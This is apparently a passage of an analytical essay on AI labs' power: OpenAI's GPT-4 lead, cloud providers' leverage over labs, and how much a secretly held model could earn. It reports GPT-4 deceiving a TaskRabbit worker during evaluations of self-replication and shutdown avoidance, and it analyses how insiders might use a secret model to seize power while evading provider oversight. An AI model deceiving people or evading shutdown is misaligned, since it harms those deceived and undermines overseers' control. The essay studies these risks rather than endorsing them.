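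Several later disclosures let us trace OpenAI's gains year by year. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave its annualized revenue and data center capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converted that capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip at its rated speed. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, summarized leaked accounts that include full-year revenue for 2024. The Decoder reported talks about a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion around the end of 2023, and Fortune (2024) put the valuation in the sale itself at around $80 billion. OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) announced a further $6.6 billion in October 2024. Quartz (2026), reporting on the trial of Musk's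 lawsuit, listed Microsoft's successive investments.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 1 million within five days of launch | about 100 million a week | over 250 million a week (October) | Kahn, The Decoder, OpenAI |
| Revenue | just under $30 million (projected) | $2 billion annualized | $3.7 billion for the year, $6 billion annualized | Kahn, Friar, Garfinkle |
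| Valuation | $29 billion (reported January 2023) | $80 billion to $86 billion | $157 billion (October) | Kahn, The Decoder, Fortune, OpenAI |
| Microsoft's total investment | up to $3 billion | about $13 billion | at least $13 billion | GeekWire, Quartz |
| Compute at year end | – | about 100,000 H100-equivalents (0.2 gigawatts) | about 400,000 H100-equivalents (0.6 gigawatts) | Epoch AI, Friar |

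OpenAI's political access grew, though there is no yearly figure for it. In May 2023 the White House invited Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to discuss AI risks. Later that month Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

Friar argues that compute set the pace of this growth. The figures fit her claim closely, with OpenAI having about $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt of capacity in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But a chief financial officer who has to raise money for data centers has a strong incentive to make this case, and more revenue also lets a company rent more compute. The 50 million people whom OpenAI turned away are better evidence that compute limited its growth, at least in early 2023. Demand then far exceeded what its servers could handle, and a more capable model would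 not have fixed that shortage.

### What the lead did not become

OpenAI's revenue came with an operating loss of $8.78 billion in 2024, more than twice its sales. The company also remained dependent on Microsoft, which was its only provider of compute in 2023 and held approval rights over major changes to its structure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that planning documents from early 2023 showed Microsoft aiming for a return of $92 billion on its roughly $13 billion investment. By 2025 OpenAI had other cloud suppliers, but its bill from Microsoft still came to $17 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue that year was $13 billion. This is close to what Teece would have predicted for an inventor that depends on someone else's specialized assets.

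OpenAI didn't gain control over regulation either. Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman had asked for, and in 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI. OpenAI's access to policymakers wasn't exclusive, since the heads of rival companies had also been at the White House meeting. The lead also didn't make Altman's own position secure, since OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, though he returned within days.

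By the four grades of power, OpenAI gained a great deal of revenue and about a year in which customers could not buy an equally good model from anyone else. It also gained some political influence, which it shared with competitors, but nothing close to control of a state.

### How rivals caught up

OpenAI tried to keep its methods secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing safety and the "competitive landscape". The secrecy delayed rivals by at most a year, and perhaps less.

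One reason is that the general method for building GPT-4 was already public. GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. Its competitors knew these techniques well, and some had helped invent them. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until about two years before GPT-4's release. The GPT-4 system card lists the unwritten knowledge that scientists carry between organizations as one thing that can speed up a race.

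ChatGPT's success also showed competitors and investors that its techniques were very valuable commercially. Google had been working on conversational AI for years, but ChatGPT's popularity caught it off guard, and it reportedly declared an internal "code red" to speed up its own release (Fortune, 2023). Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with starting the boom in AI data centers, and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Nvidia also sold its chips to OpenAI's competitors. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and its share had been smaller a year earlier. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024, so catching up did not require an equal budget.

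OpenAI had anticipated some of this before releasing GPT-4, when it asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would each slow the race. A separate assessment concluded that GPT-4 would probably affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of such worries, and it went ahead with the launch in March.

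However, delaying GPT-4 longer might not have protected the lead for long, because ChatGPT had already alarmed Google and the race had begun three months before GPT-4 came out. To avoid provoking its rivals, OpenAI would have had to hold back both products and give up nearly all of the growth in the table.

### Did the gains come from the lead or from the launch?

The skeptics' interpretation is that OpenAI got rich by releasing things, and the timing supports them. Seven private months with the better model produced some productivity gains for a small staff and an impressive dinner. Two public months with the worse model produced 100 million users. Google's experience points the same way. It had conversational AI, enormous data centers, plenty of cash and more customers than almost any company on earth, and it had gained little from its chatbots while it kept them in house. (Google's systems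 may simply have been worse at the time, which would make the comparison less telling.)

OpenAI's growth after its lead ended also suggests that capability was not the main reason for its success. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in March 2024, yet OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $6 billion at the end of 2024, and its weekly users more than doubled. By the time the lead ended, people knew ChatGPT's name and had built habits and software around it. OpenAI had turned a temporary capability lead into a lasting distribution advantage, which it could do only because it was selling a product during the lead.

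OpenAI spent the months before GPT-4's release preparing a product, and never tried to use the model secretly for profit or power. That may be why those months produced little, so skeptics can't take them as proof that a secret model is useless.

GPT-4 was also poorly suited to such an attempt. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether early versions could make money, copy themselves to new servers and avoid being shut down. In one trial the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. Overall, though, the testers found it ineffective at acquiring resources or spreading on its own. Security experts reported that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The testers had not trained the model further for these tasks, and the released version was somewhat more capable, so the results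 understate what OpenAI could have done with it. Even so, they show a model far weaker than those AI companies were keeping in house by 2026.

The GPT-4 lead also seems to have helped OpenAI after the period the table covers, by bringing in capital that paid for much stronger models later. The money went largely into compute, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, seventeen times as many as two years before. But the boom paid for OpenAI's competitors too, which makes it hard to see the lead as a route to domination. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's $852 billion, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $47 billion.

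OpenAI's experience is good evidence about models that are useful assistants but can't replace skilled staff. A company with such a model needs customers, servers and a partner with money, and has little to gain by hiding the model for long. The case is much weaker evidence about a model that could do the staff's work by itself. GPT-4 gave 300 people a better assistant while nearly every other input in the production function stayed scarce. OpenAI never had a thousand times as much thinking as before, so its experience can't show how well thinking on that scale would substitute for the other inputs.

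## How far do cloud companies control what an AI lab can do?

A thousandfold increase in AI thinking would have to run on computer chips. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and it does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, each taking up one byte. The file is then 2,000 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone who stole the file would need at least 25 of these chips just to load it.

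How much work a model does depends on how many copies run at the same time. A few servers might do the work of an extra department. Doing the work of a large institution takes thousands of chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Those companies may therefore be able to veto what a lab does with a private capability edge.

### What 1% of OpenAI's compute could run

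At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents was 17,000. The number of copies that could run on this depends on figures that labs don't publish. The calculation below assumes that:

1. The model uses 200 billion of its parameters to produce each token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long.
2. Each of those parameters costs two arithmetic operations per token.
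3. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, but manages only 5% of that when generating text, because it spends most of its time fetching data from memory.
4. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second without pausing.

The chips' combined output is then

17,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.05 / (2 × 200 × 10^9) = 4.25 million tokens per second

That is enough for 85,000 copies, or five per chip. Each copy could work 168 hours a week, so if it did as much per hour as a skilled employee, together they would do the work of about 357,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

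This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the model used 2 trillion parameters per token, only 8,500 copies would fit. A company that had the model attempt every task ten times and kept the best attempt would get a tenth as much finished work. But even 8,500 copies would be a huge addition to a company like OpenAI in 2022, which had about 300 employees. So a small fraction of a leading lab's compute could staff a very large office, provided the model can do the jobs. That fraction would not be enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers or train the next frontier model on a competitive schedule.

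### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Data centers take time to install new chips, so Epoch AI guesses that only 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI's 10% to 15% share is of that smaller number. The five best-supplied AI developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for the labs inside Google and Meta, whose parent companies also need chips for advertising, video feeds and (in Google's case) cloud customers.

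| End of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Owned by the company | Used for its frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | little, mostly rents | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | little, mostly rents | probably over 1 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 550,000 at its two main sites | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google | about 5 million | probably under half of what it owns |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | perhaps half of what it owns |

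Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. The five largest hyperscalers (owners of very large data centers, most of whom rent out capacity) are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry, so they became much bigger users of compute but still rented it.

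The leading labs' share of compute use could keep rising. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Cloud companies would then have few other large customers for AI chips, which would considerably strengthen the labs' bargaining position.

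Cloud companies also run the labs' models on machines that the labs don't operate. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Counting the chips Microsoft uses for this might add 25% to OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI gets only a share of the revenue from them and can't redirect them to other tasks.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, revealed far more about a lab's compute contracts than outsiders had known. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus and put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term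 compute* (Rijo, 2026). The totals in the press differ because they cover different, partly overlapping kinds of contract, some with minimum payments and others with maximum ones.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the four largest cloud agreements as of October. An amendment raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | Who can leave, and when |
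|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | either side, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic, on the same condition |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Anthropic, on the same condition, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |

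SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the only supplier in the table with a stated right to end its contract. Google, Amazon and Microsoft very likely have some right to suspend service, since cloud companies' standard terms let them cut off customers who endanger security or break the law. But a customer that spends $100 billion negotiates its own terms, and Zinner gives only Anthropic's rights to end those three contracts.

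OpenAI's obligations are about as large but much less transparent. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts them at $730.4 billion, including $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms for most of the $730.4 billion.

Anthropic has warned investors about the danger of relying on competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete. In an amendment, Anthropic added that some suppliers rely on borrowed money, so the capacity they have promised may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments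 are conditional or open to termination. By 19 November, one condition had failed. The industry analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic could now terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda because Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing a building.

### What a provider could do about misuse

If a few executives at a lab used its best model to try to take over a market or gain power over a government, a cloud provider could respond in several ways. But it would have to notice, want to act, and act soon enough to make a difference.

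A provider can refuse to supply more compute even if it hasn't noticed anything wrong, because it may want the chips for itself. Refusal would have hurt a fast-growing lab in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, after planning for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so if a lab expected similar growth and its suppliers froze its capacity for a year, it would end up with about a quarter of the compute it had planned for. But the lab would keep the chips it already rents, and signed contracts oblige its suppliers to deliver more. Refusal can therefore strongly limit a plan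 that depends on rapid growth, but not one that needs only 1% of today's compute.

Cutting off service that a lab already has would be much faster. The provider controls the buildings, power and network, so it could do this within hours whatever the contract says, leaving the courts to settle damages afterwards. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site. But Parler was a tiny customer, while Anthropic accounts for a large part of its suppliers' business, and Anthropic's own customers would lose service too. A provider would want strong evidence before cutting Anthropic off, and would probably have to get it from someone else, such as a whistleblower, a victim or an intelligence agency.

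Musk has gone further than any other supplier in claiming such a right. When SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center in May 2026, Musk wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found nothing about this in the press release and could not establish whether the contract included it. Musk later gave a more ordinary reason for wanting the chips back, which was that SpaceX might need them if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, SpaceXAI must give 90 days' notice and cannot do so before January 2027, so an orderly exit could not finish before April. Giving notice is some use in a price dispute, but it would be far too slow to stop a fast-moving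 attempt to seize power. SpaceX would have to break the contract to do that.

The provider's biggest weakness is its limited view of what customers do with its chips. It knows how many chips a customer is using, how heavily they are used, how much electricity they draw and how much data goes in and out. From this it can probably distinguish a training run, in which thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, from a service whose load rises and falls with the working day. These patterns are commercially valuable, which is why Anthropic worries about competitors, but they are nearly useless for detecting this kind of misuse, because a model drafting legal contracts and a model planning a coup produce much the same load. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the lab's prompts and outputs, which cloud companies generally promise business customers not to do. The provider could see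 more where it runs the model itself, but those services carry released models, and a lab would keep its secret ones on machines it operates.

A cloud provider has little say as a shareholder. Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's caps it at 14.99%, though either company can waive its cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting stock. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board, so a provider cannot vote out the chief executive.

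The money that suppliers have promised but not yet provided gives them more influence than their shares do. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions, and Amazon up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as compute capacity comes online. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept interest-bearing notes for up to $42 billion of the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. These terms give the suppliers good reason to watch Anthropic's finances, but not what its staff do with unreleased models. A dispute over the terms would also take months.

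A government order would remove most of a provider's reasons to hesitate. The provider would no longer need to judge the evidence, it would have a defense if the lab sued, and it would risk its own contracts and licenses by refusing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX are all American companies, so the US government could instruct them all at once. It showed in June 2026 that it was prepared to act against a lab. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic sending senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against an export control, while the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. However, the department's dispute with Anthropic was over military uses of Claude, not a power grab by insiders.

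This route is the most effective, but it depends on officials knowing what is happening and opposing it. If the insiders had officials on their side, the government could order cloud companies to keep the lab running or to cut off a rival.

### Why the veto may not hold

Cloud companies and AI labs depend on each other. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. The hyperscalers also own shares in the labs and sell the labs' models to their own clients. The law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) concludes that the two sides are tying themselves together in ways that neither can easily undo.

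This protects a lab well against commercial bullying. It also makes a provider likely to ignore ambiguous evidence of a power grab, and the early evidence would probably be ambiguous. It would matter much less once the evidence was clear, because Amazon's directors would not accept a coup in the country where they live to keep any contract.

Google and SpaceXAI are much harder for outsiders to restrain because they own their chips. Epoch AI doesn't know whether Google's DeepMind lab has more compute than OpenAI, but no separate company could cut DeepMind off, since its leaders and the managers of Google's data centers work for the same chief executive. SpaceXAI is smaller, although it was planning to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Both companies still buy electricity and new chips from others, so suppliers can limit how fast they grow but have little control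 over the compute they already have. Both can also use their data centers against competitors. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data center now controls how people can apply AI.

Labs that rent compute can protect themselves by spreading their work across suppliers. Anthropic uses four families of chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and told investors it had spent years building software to distribute work among them. If it rented equally from four suppliers, losing one would leave it with three-quarters of its compute. Moving the work would still take effort because engineers tune a model closely to one kind of chip, and BCLP says training is especially hard to move. Running a finished model is easier to move, and that is mainly what someone in a hurry to use a capability edge needs to do.

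A partial compute cutoff might not prevent small-scale misuse. Losing 95% of its compute would be commercially catastrophic for OpenAI, but the remaining 85,000 H100-equivalents could still run 425,000 copies of its model under the earlier assumptions. To prevent such misuse, providers would have to act together and cut off almost all of the company's compute. Several competing companies are unlikely to do that voluntarily within a few days, although a government could force them to.

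Better efficiency would weaken the veto further. If engineers, or the model itself, found a way to generate text with a tenth of the computation, 1,700 H100-equivalents would do the work of 17,000. Labs have so far wanted more compute however efficiently they used it, as one would expect of companies racing to serve customers. Anthropic's fixed and minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. A group with a limited goal could instead use the savings to get by with fewer chips, which would be less conspicuous, but it would still need some.

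### How long independence takes

A lab can find a new compute supplier quickly if one has spare chips. Anthropic expected more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1 within a month of announcing the deal, because SpaceX had already built the site and moved its own training elsewhere. But getting compute quickly is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and said it cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. It gave this as one of two main reasons for swinging from an operating profit to a loss.

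Anthropic can sign contracts for new compute quickly, as The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows, but it generally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes the company's attempt to depend less on cloud companies, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic secures buildings and power first and leases the chips later. Its first dedicated data center of this kind opened in 2026. By June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases due to start between 2026 and 2028.

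Even then, Anthropic will own little of what it uses. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Under Anthropic Direct, other companies will secure the land and power and manage the data centers, while chip lessors such as Broadcom supply the hardware. A landlord with no AI models of its own has less reason than Google to pressure Anthropic and probably learns less about Anthropic's plans, but it can still cut off Anthropic's access to the data center. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, which would reduce their reliance on the electricity grid, but other companies will probably run those too.

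How long a lab would need to become independent of cloud companies depends mostly on how much computing power it needs. The 17,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would draw about 19 megawatts, judging by OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of this size would cost about $260 million a year. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A rich lab that could get the chips and a building with enough power could therefore probably have its own small cluster in three to twelve months.

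Replacing most of the computing capacity a leading lab rents would be a much bigger job. The delivery dates in Anthropic's contracts suggest it would take two to four years, and the company expects some of the additional Google-designed chips it has ordered to arrive as late as 2031. Anthropic would have to keep paying its current suppliers in the meantime. Making its own chips as well would take even longer.

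AI research could speed up greatly during those years. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If research speeds up and construction does not, OpenAI and Anthropic will still be renting computing power when their private edge is growing fastest. Cloud companies could then stop them from using that edge on a vast scale, but would need someone inside the lab to tell them about a small misuse.

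## How much money could a secret AI capability raise?

A private cluster of 17,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $260 million a year, so a group that wanted to use an AI model secretly for long would need to earn money from it. In a March 2026 post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that the financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He thought this would be better than charging software developers for metered access to the model, so the first lab to build one would keep quiet about it for as long as it could.

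A lab could also use the model to build and sell software or other products, or to do contract work. All of these markets are much larger than the cost of the cluster. In 2025, non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion and banks took in $260.7 billion from trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend roughly $1.4 trillion on software in 2026 and $1.9 trillion on IT services, which include much of the contract work an AI could do. The times and starting capital in the table are rough estimates for a company that already has the model and the chips.

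| | Trading | Software and other products | Contract work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the market | $375 billion a year | $1.4 trillion a year (software only) | $1.9 trillion a year (IT services only) |
| Time to first income | days | one to six months | weeks for small jobs, many months for large contracts |
| Starting capital | hundreds of millions of dollars, for profits that would matter to a lab | a few million dollars, plus marketing | very little |
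| What caps it | the trader's own effect on prices | winning customers before rivals copy the product | finding clients who trust an unknown supplier |

### How much a market can absorb

Someone who buys a lot of a stock pushes its price up, and so pays more for each further share. A strategy's market capacity is the amount of money it can trade before this effect cancels the profit. Researchers have measured the effect many times and usually find a square-root law:

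price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price move, and daily volume is the amount of the stock traded in a day. The full formula includes a constant, usually close to one. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange, found that the exponent clustered around one half, as the law predicts.

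Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and trades $1 billion a day, and an AI correctly predicts that it will rise by 1%. If the AI's owner buys $250 million of the stock, a quarter of the day's volume, the purchase raises the price by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. The price has then already risen by the predicted amount, so buying more would earn nothing.

The owner still profits on the shares it bought earlier. If the price rises along the square-root curve while the order is being filled, the owner pays an average of two-thirds of 1% more than the starting price. That leaves a gain of a third of 1%, or about $830,000 on $250 million, if the owner can sell at the higher price without pushing it back down. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the most profitable order shrinks to about $62 million and the gain to about $210,000.

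Even if each of these trades made $830,000, it would take 12,000 of them to make $10 billion in a year, or 48 every trading day. Only the largest companies have $1 billion of their shares traded each day, and each prediction would have to be independent of the others.

Trading more slowly does not help much. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that an order's impact does not depend on how long the trader takes to fill it. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) reports that the law holds only approximately, for orders that are a small enough share of volume and that traders fill neither very fast nor very slowly. A quarter of a day's volume is large by that standard, so the example gives only a rough estimate. Researchers also disagree about why the law holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

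Under the same formula, the best order size grows with the square of the predicted price move, and the gain per dollar grows with the move itself, so the largest possible gain grows with the cube of the move. In theory, an AI that could find 2% moves where others find 1% moves would make eight times as much from each. It could also look for predictable moves in bonds, currencies and commodities worldwide. Market capacity therefore isn't fixed, and today's trading revenue isn't a ceiling on what a superhuman trader could earn. But the people on the other side of its trades would lose money, and they could respond by quoting worse prices or trading less, which would reduce its capacity again.

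### What the best traders earn

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund has probably the best long-term record of any trading operation. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return at about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Yet Renaissance has long kept the fund to around $10 billion by regularly paying out its gains, and it removed the last outside investors in 2005. Medallion makes enormous numbers of short-lived trades with small edges, and bigger orders would move prices against it. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, only about half of OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

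Other firms make more by doing several kinds of business. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026), which argues for much the same strategy as Mollick's post, estimates that the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year and a single firm as much as $50 billion. The industry figure falls between the $114 billion that non-bank firms took in and the $375 billion total with banks included. Neither total is a good measure of what a secret AI could win, because banks earn much of their share by arranging trades for clients. The closest match is the $84.3 billion that non-bank firms made in 2025 by trading and investing their own capital.

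The figure of $50 billion for one firm was too high for 2025 but may be right for 2026. Jane Street, the most successful of these firms, made $39.6 billion in 2025, while Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading made about $12 billion each (Sen 2026, Reuters). By mid-August 2026, Jane Street had passed $40 billion for the year (Sen 2026, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*).

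Part of that money came from Jane Street's shares in the AI company Anthropic, which rose in value and boosted the firm's 2025 profits. Jane Street bought nearly $100 million of the shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Chinese technology writer 桦林舞王 (*美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍*, 2026) calculated that they had gained more than fiftyfold by the middle of 2026.

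Starting capital is as serious a constraint as market capacity. At Medallion's average return, with all gains reinvested, $10 million would take nearly 14 years to become $10 billion, and $1 billion would take four and a half. An AI might do far better while the sums were small, but even at 1% every trading day, or about twelvefold a year, it would need almost three years to turn $10 million into $10 billion. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so somebody who started with $10 million would probably lose the edge long before the money became important. At that rate of return, a lab that could put in $1 billion at once might reach $10 billion in under a year.

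A trader can also grow faster by borrowing, but may then be forced to sell when prices fall, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness was in July 2026. Its founder, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had bet heavily on companies that supply AI data centers. The fund had put about a quarter of its net assets into the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Their shares fell 29% and 47% that month. The fund had borrowed so much that it had to sell most of its holdings to Ken Griffin's Citadel at about a 10% discount. Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost $15 billion in July, its first losing month in a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*).

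Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the first priority when betting on AI was to avoid being wiped out. The companies he backed kept growing quickly, so he may well have been right about the industry. But the fund could not stay solvent through a bad month, and Citadel, which had cash available, collected part of the gain.

### Language models as traders

Situational Awareness was also using AI. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, reports that the fund spent about $18 million a year on Anthropic's Claude and lost 65% in a single quarter. The loss is poor evidence about AI's trading skill, because nobody outside the fund knows which decisions Claude influenced.

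Public contests are a little more informative. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six leading models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money, and four lost money. The contests of early 2026 went no better, according to the Bloomberg story *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing* (Lee, 2026). These trials were short and the sums were small, so luck played a large part.

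The investment firm Elm Wealth ran a more revealing experiment, described in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). Each model started with an imaginary $1 million and played through 15 days from 2008 to 2022. For each day, it received the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves removed. It then bet on American stocks and government bonds, and could use borrowed money.

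The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, guessed the direction correctly 68% of the time and finished with $3.3 million on average. In an earlier version of the game, five successful professional traders averaged $2.3 million, and 120 people with financial training roughly broke even. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 55% of the time but lost nearly half its money because its bets were far too large. The models could explain the standard rules for sizing a bet but didn't apply them. After Elm Wealth had them read its book on bet sizing, they cut their bets sharply and all of them made money.

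Bet sizing therefore looks like a fixable weakness. The 68% accuracy matters more, because no model did better even when given the next day's newspaper. The models might also have remembered some of those days from their training data, although Elm Wealth monitored their reasoning for signs of that. Expecting a 1% move in a stock with 2% volatility implies guessing its direction correctly about 81% of the time, if the size of a move is unrelated to whether the guess is right. At 68%, the expected move falls to about 0.57%, and the largest gain from the stock in the earlier example falls from $830,000 to about $155,000.

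The models in these tests are well behind those of December 2026, and the tests cover only one way of using them. Levine's column *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (2026) distinguishes asking a chatbot what to buy from training a model on past prices, which quantitative hedge funds already do. A lab with a strong unreleased model would more likely have thousands of copies do the work of a quantitative fund's researchers, looking for patterns and testing them. According to *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026), models had become good enough at mathematics by March 2026 to plausibly help with such research. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. No public test measures how much money that skill would make in a market, where the answers are noisy and change as other people learn them.

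### Products and contract work

The square-root law doesn't apply to selling software, since the ten-thousandth customer pays as much as the first and may cost little extra to serve. A strong model could write the product in days, but customers usually take months to hear about it, try it and trust it with their data. The fastest revenue growth has probably come from the AI labs themselves. Anthropic said that Claude Code, its programming tool, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its general release in 2025. But Claude Code ran on models that Anthropic also sold openly, and Anthropic was already famous.

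*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the newsletter Big Technology, argues that a lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older AI. If one or two labs have a long lead, they should instead sell their models at a high markup. If several labs are level, the profits go to whoever builds the best products. Established software companies would be vulnerable because their old products and resistance to change slow them down. Anthropic did something similar but milder in 2025, when it cut off the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude while promoting Claude Code to the same customers. Windsurf was in talks to be bought by OpenAI at the time.

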